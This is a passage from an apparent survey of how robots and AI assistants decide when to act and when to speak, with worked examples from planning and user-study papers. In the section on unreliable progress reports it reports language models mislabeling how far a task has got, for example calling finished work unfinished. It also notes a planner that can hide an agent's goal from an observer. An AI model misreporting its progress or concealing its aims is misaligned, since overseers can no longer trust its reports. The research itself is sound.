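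Route 1 goes through the passage from P2 to P3 and takes eight ordinary moves, for a total cost of 80. The robot has to tell the commander that the passage is clear, or she will think the route is impossible. It also has to tell her that the corridor from P16 to P17 is blocked, or she will think her own route is better.

Route 2 goes through the door at P8. It takes seven ordinary moves, plus opening the door and going through it, for a total of $70 + 10 + 20 = 100$. The robot still has to tell her about the corridor from P16 to P17, but not about the door, because she will see it open.

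If each message costs $c$, the totals are

$$\text{Route 1: } 80 + 2c \qquad\qquad \text{Route 2: } 100 + c$$

They are equal at $c = 20$. The robot should take Route 1 and send both messages if $c$ is lower, and take the door and send one message if it is higher.

| Cost of a message | Route 1 | Route 2 | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 101 | Route 1 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 | Equal |
| 100 | 280 | 200 | Route 2 |

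When Sreedharan and colleagues ran the planner, it chose Route 1 with a message cost of 1 and Route 2 with a message cost of 100. Route 2's advantage comes entirely from the side effect of opening the door, from which the commander learns something the robot would otherwise have to send in a second message. Without that side effect, Route 2 would cost $100 + 2c$ and would be worse than Route 1 at any message cost.

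Another route runs from P5 to P6 through rubble that both of them know about. It needs the same single message as the door route, so the robot would prefer it only if the route itself had a lower cost. With these costs it evidently doesn't, because clearing the rubble alone has a cost of 50.

The calculation treats the two routes as equally clear to the commander, but they may not seem so to her. On Route 1, she has both explanations before the robot moves. On Route 2, she watches the robot head for a door she thinks is locked, and learns that it's unlocked only when the robot opens it. The optimality test applies to the finished plan, so it adds no penalty for her temporary confusion. A nervous commander might well interrupt the robot before it reaches the door.

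Sreedharan and colleagues also tried replacing the strict optimality test with a penalty for plans that look suboptimal. The robot then took the door route without sending a message. If the penalty is a fixed amount $q$, the robot leaves out the message about the corridor from P16 to P17 whenever $q < c$. This saves effort on the current trip, but the commander still believes the corridor is clear.

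### Setting the price of a message

A designer who wants the robot to stick to its own best plan can assign messages a low cost. If the total cost of all possible explanations is no more than the difference in cost between the robot's best plan and its next-best one, no detour can save enough on messages to be worthwhile. Sreedharan and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the planner returns one of the robot's best plans with the shortest explanation available for any of them. The proof covers problems in which task actions have no epistemic side effects.

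The book by Sreedharan and colleagues puts all these cases into one formula. The robot minimizes

$$w_1\, C(\pi) + w_2\, C(\mathcal{E}) + w_3\, C_{IE}(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E})$$

where the last term is a penalty for how odd the plan still looks after the explanation. If the robot must remove all the oddness, the formula produces plans like the two rescue routes. If the plan must also be the robot's best, only the explanation is left to minimize.

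They suggest that the same approach would work for other kinds of clear behavior. To be legible, a robot could name its goal instead of bending its path. To be predictable, it could commit to certain steps in a certain order, which would rule out many of the ways it might otherwise continue. This commitment could help even an observer who already has the right model, because she may not know which of several good plans the robot will follow. The book describes one special case that researchers have tried, in which a mixed-reality display highlighted the blocks a robot might use next.

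*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies a similar idea to legible behavior alone. It transforms the robot's planning problem into the version the observer sees, then uses that version to estimate which goal she will infer.

### How many problems the planner solves

Sreedharan and colleagues compared their planner with an approximate version of the search behind MEGA on five standard kinds of planning problem, with 15 problems of each kind. They created the human models by making ten random changes to the robot's model, or five in the gripper and truck problems.

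| Problems solved out of 15 | Expectation-aware planner | Search through corrected models |
|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 13 | 13 |
| Elevators | 15 | 1 |
| Robot with grippers | 5 | 6 |
| Trucks and drivers | 4 | 2 |
| Satellites | 2 | 0 |

The new planner solved 39 of the 75 problems and the older search solved 22, but 14 of the 17 extra solutions came from the elevator problems. The two methods were about equal in the other four groups, and both failed on most of the gripper, truck and satellite problems. The new planner can use standard techniques for estimating how far a partial plan is from the goal, which probably helps most when there are many possible explanations. The comparison required all explanations to come at the start of the plan, so it provides little evidence about plans that mix messages with informative actions.

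No people took part. Sreedharan and colleagues cite earlier studies of explanations, explicable plans, balanced plans and informative movements, which support parts of the approach separately. None covers a plan that relies on a person both noticing an open door and understanding a message. It would be fairly easy to test whether commanders conclude that the door was unlocked, and whether they do so before asking about it.

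### When the observer is unsure

The commander in these examples is certain of all her beliefs, even the mistaken ones. Miura and Zilberstein (2024) instead model an observer with probabilistic beliefs. They extend their 2021 observer-aware Markov decision process so that at each step the agent chooses both an action $a$ and a message $m$, which can be silence. Only the action affects the physical world, but both change the observer's belief through the Bayesian update described earlier. They call the extended model a communicative observer-aware process.

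The reward is a mixture of two parts:

$$R = \lambda\, R_{\text{task}}(s, a, m) + (1 - \lambda)\, R_{\text{belief}}(b)$$

The task part includes penalties for moving and for sending messages. The belief part can be the same legibility reward as in the 2021 process. At $\lambda = 1$, the agent ignores what the observer believes, and since messages are penalized, it sends none. As $\lambda$ falls, it takes longer routes and sends more messages to make its goal clear. With a different belief reward, the same planner can hide the agent's goal.

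One example is a robot arm that sorts food waste, diapers and water bottles into three bins. The observer knows that the robot puts food waste in the compost, but she isn't sure that it knows where the other two belong. The arm also sometimes misses the bin it aims for. If a bottle lands in the trash, she can't tell whether the robot was wrong about where bottles belong or just missed.

Suppose she thinks the robot is equally likely to aim a bottle at recycling or at the trash, and that the arm hits the wrong one 40% of the time. After seeing a bottle land in the trash, she should lower her belief that the robot knows about recycling from 0.50 to 0.40, so the action alone would mislead her if the robot does know. If the robot also announces "recycle" as it moves, and she thinks that announcement is four times as likely from a robot that knows as from one that doesn't, her belief rises to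 about 0.73. Whether the message is worth sending depends on the penalty for sending it, how clumsy the arm is and which items are still in the wrong bins.

The other everyday example is a self-driving car that has to get around an obstacle while another car approaches. Slowing down or keeping to the right suggests that it will yield, and speeding up or moving left suggests that it won't. It can also flash its headlights, though this has some downside. The car can move and signal at the same moment, so it makes sense to choose the action and the message together.

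### Waiting to say "green"

In Miura and Zilberstein's maze with colored and shaped goals, the agent is heading for C, which is green and square. Goals A and D are also green, while B and E are blue. The agent waits to say "green" until its path has mostly ruled out D, so that the word leaves only A and C as strong candidates. If it said "green" at once, the observer would still have three goals to choose from.

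The error rates from their simulations, with a true message sent 40% of the time and a false one 10%, make it possible to calculate the difference:

| When the agent says "green" | Belief in C before | Belief in C after | Goals tied with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.29 | A and D |
| After the path has fully ruled out B and D | 0.33 | 0.44 | A |

The message has a greater effect when it comes later, but that alone doesn't justify waiting. In the model, the observer multiplies the evidence from each action and message, so their order doesn't change her final belief. If the agent had said "green" immediately and then followed the same path, she would have been just as sure of C at the end and more sure along the way.

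There are other reasons to wait. The path may resolve the ambiguity and make the message unnecessary, which matters when messages are burdensome. A real listener who hears "green" might also fix on the nearest green goal and stop paying attention, although the Bayesian observer doesn't do this. The maze shows how the two channels complement each other, but a reason to prefer a particular order has to come from the burden of messages or from facts about people that this model leaves out.

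### Searching for pairs

Finding the best policy for such a process is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. If the only available message is silence, the new process is the same as the 2021 one, which was already known to be PSPACE-hard. The new process includes this special case, so it can't be easier. Miura and Zilberstein state that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which would also require it to belong to PSPACE. Their proof doesn't show this, but only the hardness matters in practice.

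They therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a choice by simulating many possible futures. Each point in the tree combines the physical situation with the observer's current belief. At each point, the search picks the option $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + k \sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

Here $Q(s,x)$ is the average result of option $x$ at point $s$ so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the search has tried $x$ at $s$. The second term favors options the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new point, it continues with the most efficient actions for the true goal and sends no messages. The search then uses the result to update the averages.

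The maze has nine moves and up to five messages, including silence, which makes up to 45 pairs. The standard search has to try each pair at least once. It would test "blue" with all nine moves, even though the goal is green and "blue" is a bad choice with any of them. Miura and Zilberstein split the decision so that the search first picks a message and then a move. After a few poor results with "blue", the search rarely tries that message again. They also tested picking the move first.

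They ran both versions on 60 random mazes and 30 recycling problems, with 10,000 simulations for each decision and 30 runs of each setup. In half of the mazes, the agent had to hide its goal. Splitting improved the results for some problems, most clearly in recycling, and made less difference in the mazes. It did worse than the standard search in only a few problems overall.

These results are about search methods. The experiments didn't compare agents that could use both actions and messages with agents limited to one or the other, so they don't show how much combining the two helps. The observer was also simulated and followed exactly the update rule the planner assumed.

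The standard search finds the best policy only if it runs long enough, and it gives no guarantee if it stops early. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents two algorithms with theoretical guarantees for the process without separate messages. One concentrates on promising states and performed about as well as the existing approach when stopped early. A communicative process is formally a special case of the same framework, so the algorithms might carry over, though the extra messages would make each problem larger.

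### What the three methods assume

All three methods choose actions and messages together, but they make different assumptions about the person on the receiving end.

| | Balanced plans | Expectation-aware planning | Communicative observer-aware process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planner knows about the human | Her exact model of the robot | Her exact model of the robot | Her starting probabilities and how she updates them |
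| What she learns from actions | Nothing | The effects she sees and any inferences the designer lists | New probabilities for each goal or ability |
| Cost of a message | 1 per correction | Set by the designer | Set by the designer |
| Does she believe messages? | Always | Always | She allows for false ones |
| What she does | Watches | Watches | Watches |

A robot that is wrong about what the commander knows can choose a worse plan. Suppose messages cost 100 and the commander has already heard from someone else that the passage from P2 to P3 is clear. Route 1 then needs only one message and costs 180. A robot that doesn't know she has heard this will still take the door route, which costs 200, and she will wonder why. Miura and Zilberstein's observer model is more flexible because the planner doesn't need to know which goal the observer has in mind, but it does need to know her starting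 probabilities and how rational and truthful she thinks the agent is. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) also models an observer whose beliefs about the agent change over time, which seems closer to how a commander would behave after the first surprise.

The assumption of a fixed message cost is easier to relax than the assumption of a known model. Miura and Zilberstein's task reward can depend on the situation as well as on the message, so in principle a message could cost more while the person is on the phone, but each of their test problems used one fixed cost. Nobody in this line of work has measured these costs with people, even though they can change the plan. In the rescue example, a designer who set $c$ at 15 would get a different route from one who set it at 25.

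When the human always believes messages, a single correction changes her mind completely. This assumption suits a commander reading a map update from a reliable robot. With a less reliable robot, she might want to see evidence, and an informative action could be more useful than a message even if the message took no effort to send. Only the communicative process can represent this, because it assigns both messages and actions a strength as evidence.

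For a team, the most restrictive assumption is that the observer is passive, because a person in a kitchen acts on her beliefs, asks questions and knows things the robot doesn't. Miura and Zilberstein show that their 2021 process is a special case of a general model of communicating agents, and one of the conditions for this result is that the observer is passive. Lepers and colleagues extend the process but keep the observer passive.

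Passive observers also appear in newer work with language models. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), a model has to give characters certain beliefs without talking to them, by moving objects and moving the characters in and out of rooms. To leave a character with an outdated belief about where an object is, it can take her out of the room before moving the object. The characters watch but do nothing on their own, so the model never has to plan for how someone will act on a belief.

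*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) gives the human a more active part, mostly as a source of information for the robot. When the robot is unsure which paths are passable, it asks only questions whose answers could change its plan. When talking is unnecessary or impractical, it estimates what the person intends from her position and direction of movement. The selective questions cut interaction cost by 51.9% without causing any task to fail, and reading her movements shortened joint tasks by 25.4% compared with the baselines. In both cases the robot is learning from the person. A planner for the pasta task would need to combine this with the methods above, because the person's next step depends on whether she knows about the salt, and the robot's next message depends on what she is about to do.

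## Deciding what to say, in what order and when

A robot that has decided to talk about its plan still has to choose which steps to mention, in what order and when. If its partner is missing a single fact, such as the one about the salt, the search for relevant belief divergences already determines the message. The choice is harder when she has no idea what the robot is doing and asks for its plan.

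Robots usually explain a plan by listing its steps from first to last. Some methods shorten the list. *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) merges actions that involve the same objects. *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams* (Singh, Baranwal and colleagues, 2020) applies Grice's maxim of quantity, under which a speaker gives as much information as the listener needs and no more. What the listener needs depends on what she already knows, and Persiani and Hellström object in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (presented at a conference in 2022, posted online in November 2025) that telling a plan in order ignores this knowledge.

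### Steps that reveal the goal

Persiani and Hellström's robot mentions the steps that tell the listener most about what it is trying to do. It keeps an estimate $P_h$ of what she believes about its plan $\pi$ and about its goal and beliefs, written together as $b$. The distance between her understanding and the truth is

$$H = -\log_2 P_h(\pi, b)$$

which is zero once she is certain of the right answer. The information gain of an utterance $o$ is the amount by which it lowers $H$:

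$$IG(o) = \log_2 \frac{P_h(o \mid \pi)}{\sum_{\pi'} P_h(o \mid \pi')\, P_h(\pi')}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability of hearing $o$ from a robot with the true plan. The bottom is the average probability of hearing $o$ over all the plans she considers possible. A step is therefore informative if few of the other plans contain it. A step that isn't in the robot's plan has a gain of minus infinity, so the robot never mentions such a step. This measure also avoids the flaw in plain entropy, because a listener who is confidently wrong has a high $H$.

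Suppose a robot in a warehouse has three possible goals, and the listener thinks they are equally likely. Each involves a blue cube, a second object and an exit:

- **Goal 1 (the true one):** a red circle and the bottom door.
- **Goal 2:** a red triangle and the bottom door.
- **Goal 3:** a red square and the top door.

The following gains hold if each goal has one plan and the robot is equally likely to mention a given step in any plan that contains it.

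| Step the robot mentions | Goals it fits | Belief in the true goal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the central corridor | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.33 | 0 bits |
| Leaving by the bottom door | 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 bits |
| Grabbing a red circle | 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 bits |

To choose several steps, the algorithm scores every combination of the required size. This is easy when choosing three steps out of ten, which has 120 combinations, but choosing five out of 25 has 53,130.

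In simulations on six standard planning domains, the most informative steps were usually those that directly achieved part of the goal. These steps tend to come late in a plan, so telling the plan backward was consistently more informative than telling it forward. For the first one or two steps told, backward order was as good as telling the most informative steps first.

Ten people then took part in a user study. In each of 12 scenarios, they saw a map of a warehouse where a robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. The program revealed the plan one sentence at a time in one of the three orders. After each sentence, participants chose among three possible goals or said they didn't know. The plans averaged 9.14 actions. The table shows how one plan began in each order, and how much of a plan participants needed on average to reach about the same accuracy.

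| | Forward | Reverse | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Go to the central corridor | Leave by the bottom door | Grab a red circle |
| Second sentence | Go to the warehouse doors | Go to the right corridor | Grab a blue cube |
| Third sentence | Enter the blue warehouse | Go to the warehouse doors | Leave by the bottom door |
| Share of the plan needed | Almost all | About half | 20% |

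With the informative order, 85% of participants' predictions named the right goal after 20% of the plan, or about two sentences. Participants also gave their first correct answer significantly earlier than with the forward order (p = 0.0014) or the reverse order (p = 0.04).

Ten people is a small sample, but the difference is large and easy to understand. The study is less informative about what a robot should say. If the listener needs to know the goal, the robot could just name it, and *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* acknowledges that naming the goal conveys the most. The participants also had no work of their own in the warehouse. Someone about to enter the central corridor would care more about where the robot is going next than about which door it will eventually use, so the forward order might be best for them.

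### What a message is worth

A fact can be very informative and still not be worth an interruption. For a team with a shared reward $R$, the value of a message $m$ is the improvement it should bring minus its cost:

$$V(m) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid m] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{silence}] - c(m)$$

The robot sends the message with the highest value, as long as that value is positive. To estimate the first two terms, it must predict how the person will act with and without the message. *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning* (2020) plans messages using an approximation of the human's beliefs. In its experiments, the agent communicated only relevant information and handled lost messages well.

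Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, tested this kind of planning with people. In their kitchen, a person makes four sandwiches while a robot arm pours four cups of juice. Both move between the same work areas but can't use one at the same time. The robot can send three types of message:

- **Inform:** it says what it is going to do and where.
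- **Ask:** it asks where the person is going.
- **Command:** it asks her to make the next sandwich at a particular place.

The cost of a message depends on the time $t$ since the robot last spoke:

$$c(t) = \begin{cases} \rho_a\, \rho_b^{\,1 - t/h} & \text{if } t < h \\ \rho_a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Unhelkar and colleagues set $\rho_a$ to 1, $\rho_b$ to 15 and the interruption interval $h$ to 3 seconds. The penalty for a message is almost 15 immediately after another one, 6.1 after one second, 2.5 after two seconds, and 1 from the third second on. Teams in the experiment lost roughly three points of reward per second, so to be worth sending, a message has to save roughly a third of a second if the robot has been quiet for a while, but about five seconds if it has just spoken.

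Suppose the robot is about to use a cooking station and thinks there is a 40% chance that the person is heading there too, in which case the team would lose 12 points. If there is an 80% chance that she would agree to use the other station, asking her should gain $0.4 \times 0.8 \times 12 = 3.84$ points on average. The request is worthwhile if two seconds have passed since the last message, but not if only one has.

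The robot learned how people move around the kitchen from three people who worked without communicating. The researchers set the effects of messages by hand, because data on conversations with robots are hard to collect. They assumed, for example, that a person answers a question 90% of the time and volunteers her destination 1% of the time. An "inform" message also commits the robot, which then receives a bonus for doing what it announced and a penalty for doing something else. Every 0.3 seconds, the planner chooses among 13 actions and messages in a problem with about 31 million states.

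Fifteen people worked with this robot, with a silent one, and with one that followed hand-written rules. Under those rules, the robot announced each new activity, asked a question when it was very unsure where the person was going, and gave a command when it expected a conflict and the person was at the pantry.

| | Team reward | Time in seconds | Messages from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 | 0 |
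| Hand-written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 | 4.4 |
| Planned messages | −236.4 | 88.4 | 5.4 |

The planned messages led to significantly higher rewards than either alternative. The robot with hand-written rules spoke less often than the planner but did slightly worse than the silent robot, so the number of messages doesn't explain the result. The planner may have picked better messages, but it also chose its movements and messages together, while the other two robots planned their movements as if they could not speak. The experiment doesn't separate these two advantages.

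The differences in completion time were not significant, and participants didn't rate the robots differently. Some wanted more back-and-forth conversation. The planner occasionally repeated itself, and Unhelkar and colleagues report that setting the costs becomes harder as the robot gets more things to say. Their model assumes that both partners can see the whole state of the task, so the person can be unaware only of the robot's intention, and the model could not represent someone who doesn't know about the salt.

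### Leaving time to react

A message also takes time. *Timing the Message* divides this into how long the listener must listen before she has heard enough to act, how long she takes to react, and how long she keeps doing what she was told. At about 0.3 seconds per word, "Slow down!" takes 0.6 seconds. An 11-word warning that also mentions a car merging from the right would take 3.3 seconds, and the cars may have collided by then. But a driver who hears only "Slow down!" may brake too hard.

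In one study, researchers trained an assistant to choose when to speak and how long its messages should be, then tested it with simulated people in a driving task and a spacecraft-landing game.

| What the assistant accounts for | Success in piloting | Success in driving |
|---|---|---|
| No delays | 22% | 28% |
| Speaking time | 94% | 87% |
| Speaking and reaction time | 97% | 93% |

Nearly all the improvement came from accounting for speaking time. In a harder version of the landing game, the full system gave short alerts near danger and longer messages once the spacecraft was stable. The system failed almost completely when the simulated pilot took three or more time steps to react, and training it for such slow reactions barely helped.

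Putting the instruction before the reason can let an assistant explain itself with less delay to its partner. In a cooking game, the assistant said, "Go down, all stations occupied." The simulated cook started moving after the first two words and learned the reason on the way. A language model estimated how quickly people would understand each message, but the researchers have not yet checked these estimates with real listeners.

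### Adapting, announcing, explaining or asking

Sometimes the partners disagree about which plans will work. In an example from Zhang and Williams (2023), in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a person gets coffee or juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person thinks any combination is fine. The robot can respond in several ways:

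- **Adapt:** it waits to see which drink she picks and fetches the matching container.
- **Announce its intent:** it says that they are having coffee, and fetches the mug.
- **Explain:** it tells her which container goes with which drink.
- **Ask:** if she seems to have decided already, it asks which drink she wants.

The method represents beliefs with possible worlds, like the epistemic planners described earlier, but each world contains a set of rules about which plans are feasible. Each agent also ranks the worlds by plausibility and believes whatever holds in all the worlds it finds most plausible, so it can hold false beliefs and later change them. Here the person considers a world without the rule about containers more plausible than one with it. The explanation eliminates the world without the rule, so she comes to believe the correct one. The announcement adds "coffee" to both worlds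 but leaves her mistaken about the rule.

After every action by either partner, the robot checks whether the task has succeeded or failed and whether the human knows. If the task is still going, the robot simulates the next three physical actions. A future in which the task can still succeed scores 1, and a failure scores 0. The robot multiplies the score by 0.9 for every explanation or question and by 0.85 for every announcement. Acting and waiting don't lower the score.

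If the person can choose her drink first, waiting scores 1 and the robot stays silent. If the robot has to fetch the container first, she might pick either drink afterwards, so staying silent scores 0.5. Announcing coffee scores 0.85 and explaining the rule scores 0.9, so the robot explains. If the penalties for announcing and explaining were reversed, the robot would announce coffee, and she could make the same mistake the next day.

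Zhang and Williams also give a score of zero to any action that would contradict what the partner believes, so the robot always explains a surprising action before taking it. An expectation-aware planner, by contrast, can have the robot show the commander that a door is unlocked by opening it in front of her.

They tested the method with pairs of simulated agents on breakfast tasks like this one, word puzzles, search and rescue, and randomly generated tasks. They compared it with a planner that assumes everyone shares its beliefs. The new method's failure rate was always lower, and given enough computing time, it also succeeded more often. When it didn't succeed, it had usually run out of time and done nothing. Its running time rose sharply with the number of rules on which the agents disagreed. No people took part, and the method assumes that both agents see every action, so it can't be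 used for the pasta task.

Silent adaptation can also leave one partner with all the work. In simulations from *Planning Interactions as an Event Handling Solution*, by Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, a robot and a person are moving boxes when the person gets distracted. A planner that can only reassign tasks gives them all to the robot, while one that can also choose to talk has the robot encourage the person, who then keeps her share. If she doesn't know where a box goes, the robot tells her. However, the second planner assumes that these conversations always work, and the researchers demonstrated it on only three cases.

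### A robot that mostly listens

The drone system in *Knowing When to Ask* uses dialogue when instructions are ambiguous and relies on observation in other tasks. If a rescuer tells the drone to pick up the medicine and deliver it to the injured person, a language model estimates which objects she might mean. If more than one is likely, the drone asks her which one she means before turning to questions about obstacles on the way.

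Each round of questions carries a penalty of 10, plus 1 for every object it covers. Asking about two obstacles together adds up to 12. Asking about one adds up to 11, with another 11 if the first answer doesn't settle the route. Asking about both at once therefore has a lower average penalty whenever the chance of needing the second answer is above 1 in 11. In one example, the drone asks about a fire and some smoke but not a net, because the answers about the fire and smoke will probably make the net irrelevant.

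In real flights with three different commands, the drone asked 1.3 questions on average, compared with 2.7 for a version that asked about every uncertainty. A version that never asked succeeded only a third of the time.

In tasks where the drone watches the person instead, it predicts which target she will go to next. It joins her if that target needs both of them and otherwise takes a different one. In real trials, its top prediction was right 95% of the time.

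The robot mostly listens here, and it doesn't work out what the person needs to know about its plan. The type of task also determines which method the system uses. The drone doesn't yet ask questions on its own when it becomes unsure of what it sees, which the researchers leave to future work.

### When language-model assistants should speak up

An assistant built on a language model can describe its plan fluently at any moment, so deciding when to do so matters more. Some systems explain their plan before they act. The robot in *ProVox* (2025) helps pack lunches and suggests the next step itself, such as adding a packet of sweets. It shows the plan on a screen, says it aloud and waits for the person to confirm. An assistant in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) offers to book a study session and says it hasn't changed the calendar yet.

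Asking for approval every time would be tiresome, but the same work found that a single intervention that went further than people wanted sharply reduced their trust. Language models used as judges were much more lenient towards such interventions, so developers who rely on them to test an assistant could easily miss the problem.

Silence during a long task also has drawbacks. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice assistant for cars with 45 people who were also doing a second task. One version worked silently and gave only the final answer, while the other also reported its planned steps and intermediate results. People found the reporting version faster and more trustworthy, and their task load was lower. A planner that treats messages only as interruptions would not account for these benefits.

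In interviews, participants wanted a lot of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable, though the amount also depended on what was at stake. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) similarly recommends that agents volunteer more information while planning or when uncertainty is high, and rely on minimal cues in familiar tasks, where people can tell what the agent will do from its actions.

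*From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) treats speaking as one of the actions a language-model planner can choose, with its own cost. In a user study in a simulated household, teams with this planner needed fewer steps than teams whose agent never communicated or always did. The silent agent saved time on talking but lost more because nobody shared information, while the agent that always communicated kept interrupting the work. Participants also trusted the selective agent significantly more than the silent one.

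Other work looks at when an assistant should speak without being asked. In *ProACT* (2026), an assistant in a group discussion decides at every turn whether to speak. It should speak only if there is evidence that the collaboration is breaking down and its contribution is likely to help, and it should stay silent if the group is already sorting out the problem. The model in *Proactive AI* (2026) also schedules when to reconsider speaking, and revises the schedule as new information arrives. Both papers are mainly about joining a conversation, but the same tests would suit a robot deciding whether to mention a change of plan.

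Good timing doesn't help if the report is wrong. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had language models handle customer-service tasks and end each reply with a label for the stage they had reached. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labeled the stage correctly more than 90% of the time before they had changed anything and almost 90% of the time after finishing. In between, they were right only 6% to 12% of the time. When models with this weakness chose a wrong label, it was usually for a stage before the work had started.

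Newer models made a different mistake. After the researchers removed some extra formatting from its replies, GPT-6 Astra labelled the stage correctly every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time at the end, when all its wrong labels described an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5 also became less accurate at the end. Someone who is told that a finished step isn't done may repeat it, like the cook who salts the water twice. Wang and colleagues advise against using such reports alone to decide whether a task continues. A conventional planner records the actions it has completed, and a language-model assistant could base its progress reports on a similar record.

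## Experiments comparing actions with explicit messages

To find out whether a robot should show or tell, researchers have to compare actions with explicit messages. The experiments on legible motion compared different movements, and the warehouse study of plan descriptions compared different sentence orders, so neither tested this. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues made the comparison in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, using a task in which a person and a robot disagree about how to carry a table.

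### Disagreeing over a table

The person and HERB, the two-armed robot from the reaching experiments, have to move a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces either the door or the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's forward sensors can then detect the exit, but someone new to the task doesn't know this. If the partners turn in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

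The robot could simply insist. In pilot studies, however, several people wanted to impose their own preference, and they lost trust in a robot that never gave way. The robot therefore estimates how easily it can persuade its partner, using two separate traits:

- **Adaptability** ($\alpha$) is the probability that she switches to the robot's direction after the two have pulled in opposite directions.
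- **Compliance** ($c$) is the probability that she switches after the robot tells her which way to turn.

The robot can't observe either trait. For each, it keeps a probability for five possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. If she keeps turning her own way after a disagreement, it updates its belief about her adaptability by

$$b'(\alpha) \propto (1 - \alpha)\, b(\alpha)$$

Ignoring a command lowers the estimate of her compliance in the same way. Suppose the robot initially considers all five values of each trait equally likely, so its average estimate of each trait is 0.5. Its estimate of her adaptability falls to 0.25 after one disagreement in which she doesn't switch, and to 0.17 after a second. Its estimate of her compliance is still 0.5, because it hasn't yet given her a command.

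In the planner, the better direction is worth 20 points and the worse one 15, and every time step reduces the value by 10%. Suppose one more attempt at persuasion takes one time step, and the robot gives way if it fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its expected value is

$$0.9\,[\,20p + 15(1 - p)\,] = 13.5 + 4.5p$$

Giving way immediately is worth 15, so another attempt makes sense only if $p$, the probability that the person complies, is above one third. After one disagreement, the estimate of $p$ is 0.25 for pulling and 0.5 for speaking, so the robot should stop pulling and speak. If the person ignores the command, the estimate for speaking also drops to 0.25, and the robot should give way. One of the simulated users in the paper produces this sequence. A robot whose model used a single trait for both pulling and speaking would have given way before speaking.

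The real planner looks further ahead and starts with unequal probabilities. Nikolaidis and colleagues measured both traits in an earlier round of the same online task and found that most people followed a command immediately.

They also tested a different kind of message, in which the robot says, "I think I know the best way of doing the task," without naming a direction. In the model, hearing this can raise a person's adaptability, so she may give way at the next disagreement. In the data used to fit the model, people who were already fairly adaptable became very adaptable after hearing it, but some stubborn people stayed stubborn.

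### What 151 people did

In the main experiment, 151 people recruited online watched videos of the task and chose which way to turn by clicking buttons. To encourage participants to start with the worse direction, the researchers told them the table was already slightly rotated that way. Each person worked with one of three robots.

| What the robot could do | People who adapted | Trust, compared with actions alone |
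|---|---|---|
| Turn the table | 60% | |
| Turn the table, or say that it thinks it knows the best way | 79% | Equivalence not shown |
| Turn the table, or give a command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% | Equivalent |

People were significantly more likely to adapt to the robot that gave commands than to either of the others. The difference between the other two, 60% and 79%, was not significant. If the groups were of similar size, each had about 50 people, too few to detect such a difference reliably, so the statement may still have had some effect.

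Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Nikolaidis and colleagues then tested whether the average ratings were equivalent, meaning within half a point of each other. They found that the commanding robot's ratings were equivalent to those of the robot that only acted, but they could not show this for the robot that made the statement. The researchers take this to mean that the statement failed to preserve trust. The test doesn't establish that conclusion, because failing to show that two averages are close doesn't show that one is lower.

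The percentages also describe the robots' policies rather than the effect of the sentences. A participant in a speaking group who gave way after the first disagreement never heard the robot speak, so the 100% includes people who adapted to an action alone.

In a follow-up, 52 more people worked with a robot that said, "I know the best way of doing the task," without "I think". Of these, 90% adapted, which was not significantly more than the 79% who adapted with the softer wording in the earlier experiment. Trust was similar for the two wordings. The researchers compared the firmer wording only with the softer one. The gap between 90% and the 60% for actions alone is much larger and might well have been significant, although the two groups took part at different times.

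### Following the robot without knowing why

Adapting shows that a participant complied, but not what they believed. People who had heard a command suggested various reasons for it in their comments. One wrote that the robot "wanted to see the doorway", which is close to the truth. Another thought it was easier for the person to move than for the robot. Both had turned the table the right way, but only the first would know what to do with another table and door.

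People who had heard the statement were more suspicious. One commented that the robot "thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered if someone had programmed it to oppose them. Nikolaidis and colleagues say the statement tells people *why* the robot acts as it does, but it gives no reason. A model-reconciliation planner would have the robot say that it can't see the exit when it faces the room, the fact missing from the person's mental model. The researchers suggest trying such a message next. Their experiment shows that an unsupported claim to know best persuades fewer people than an instruction, but it provides little evidence about explanations.

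Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast their result with a driving study by Koo and colleagues, in which people drove better when the car said there was an obstacle ahead than when it only said it was braking. A driver can see the obstacle, but nobody carrying the table could check whether the robot really knew the best way. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that robots should show people why their behavior is best when the cause is unclear. They did not test this, and the reason is hard to show in this task without letting the robot miss the door. They suggest that if a team carries many tables, letting the person see the robot fail to find the exit may work better than arguing.

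### Predicting a four-legged robot's next move

An experiment that asks people what the robot will do next gets closer to their beliefs. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The robot approached a crosswalk, turned, passed a pedestrian or started to move. Its path stayed the same within each of these scenarios, while its signals varied:

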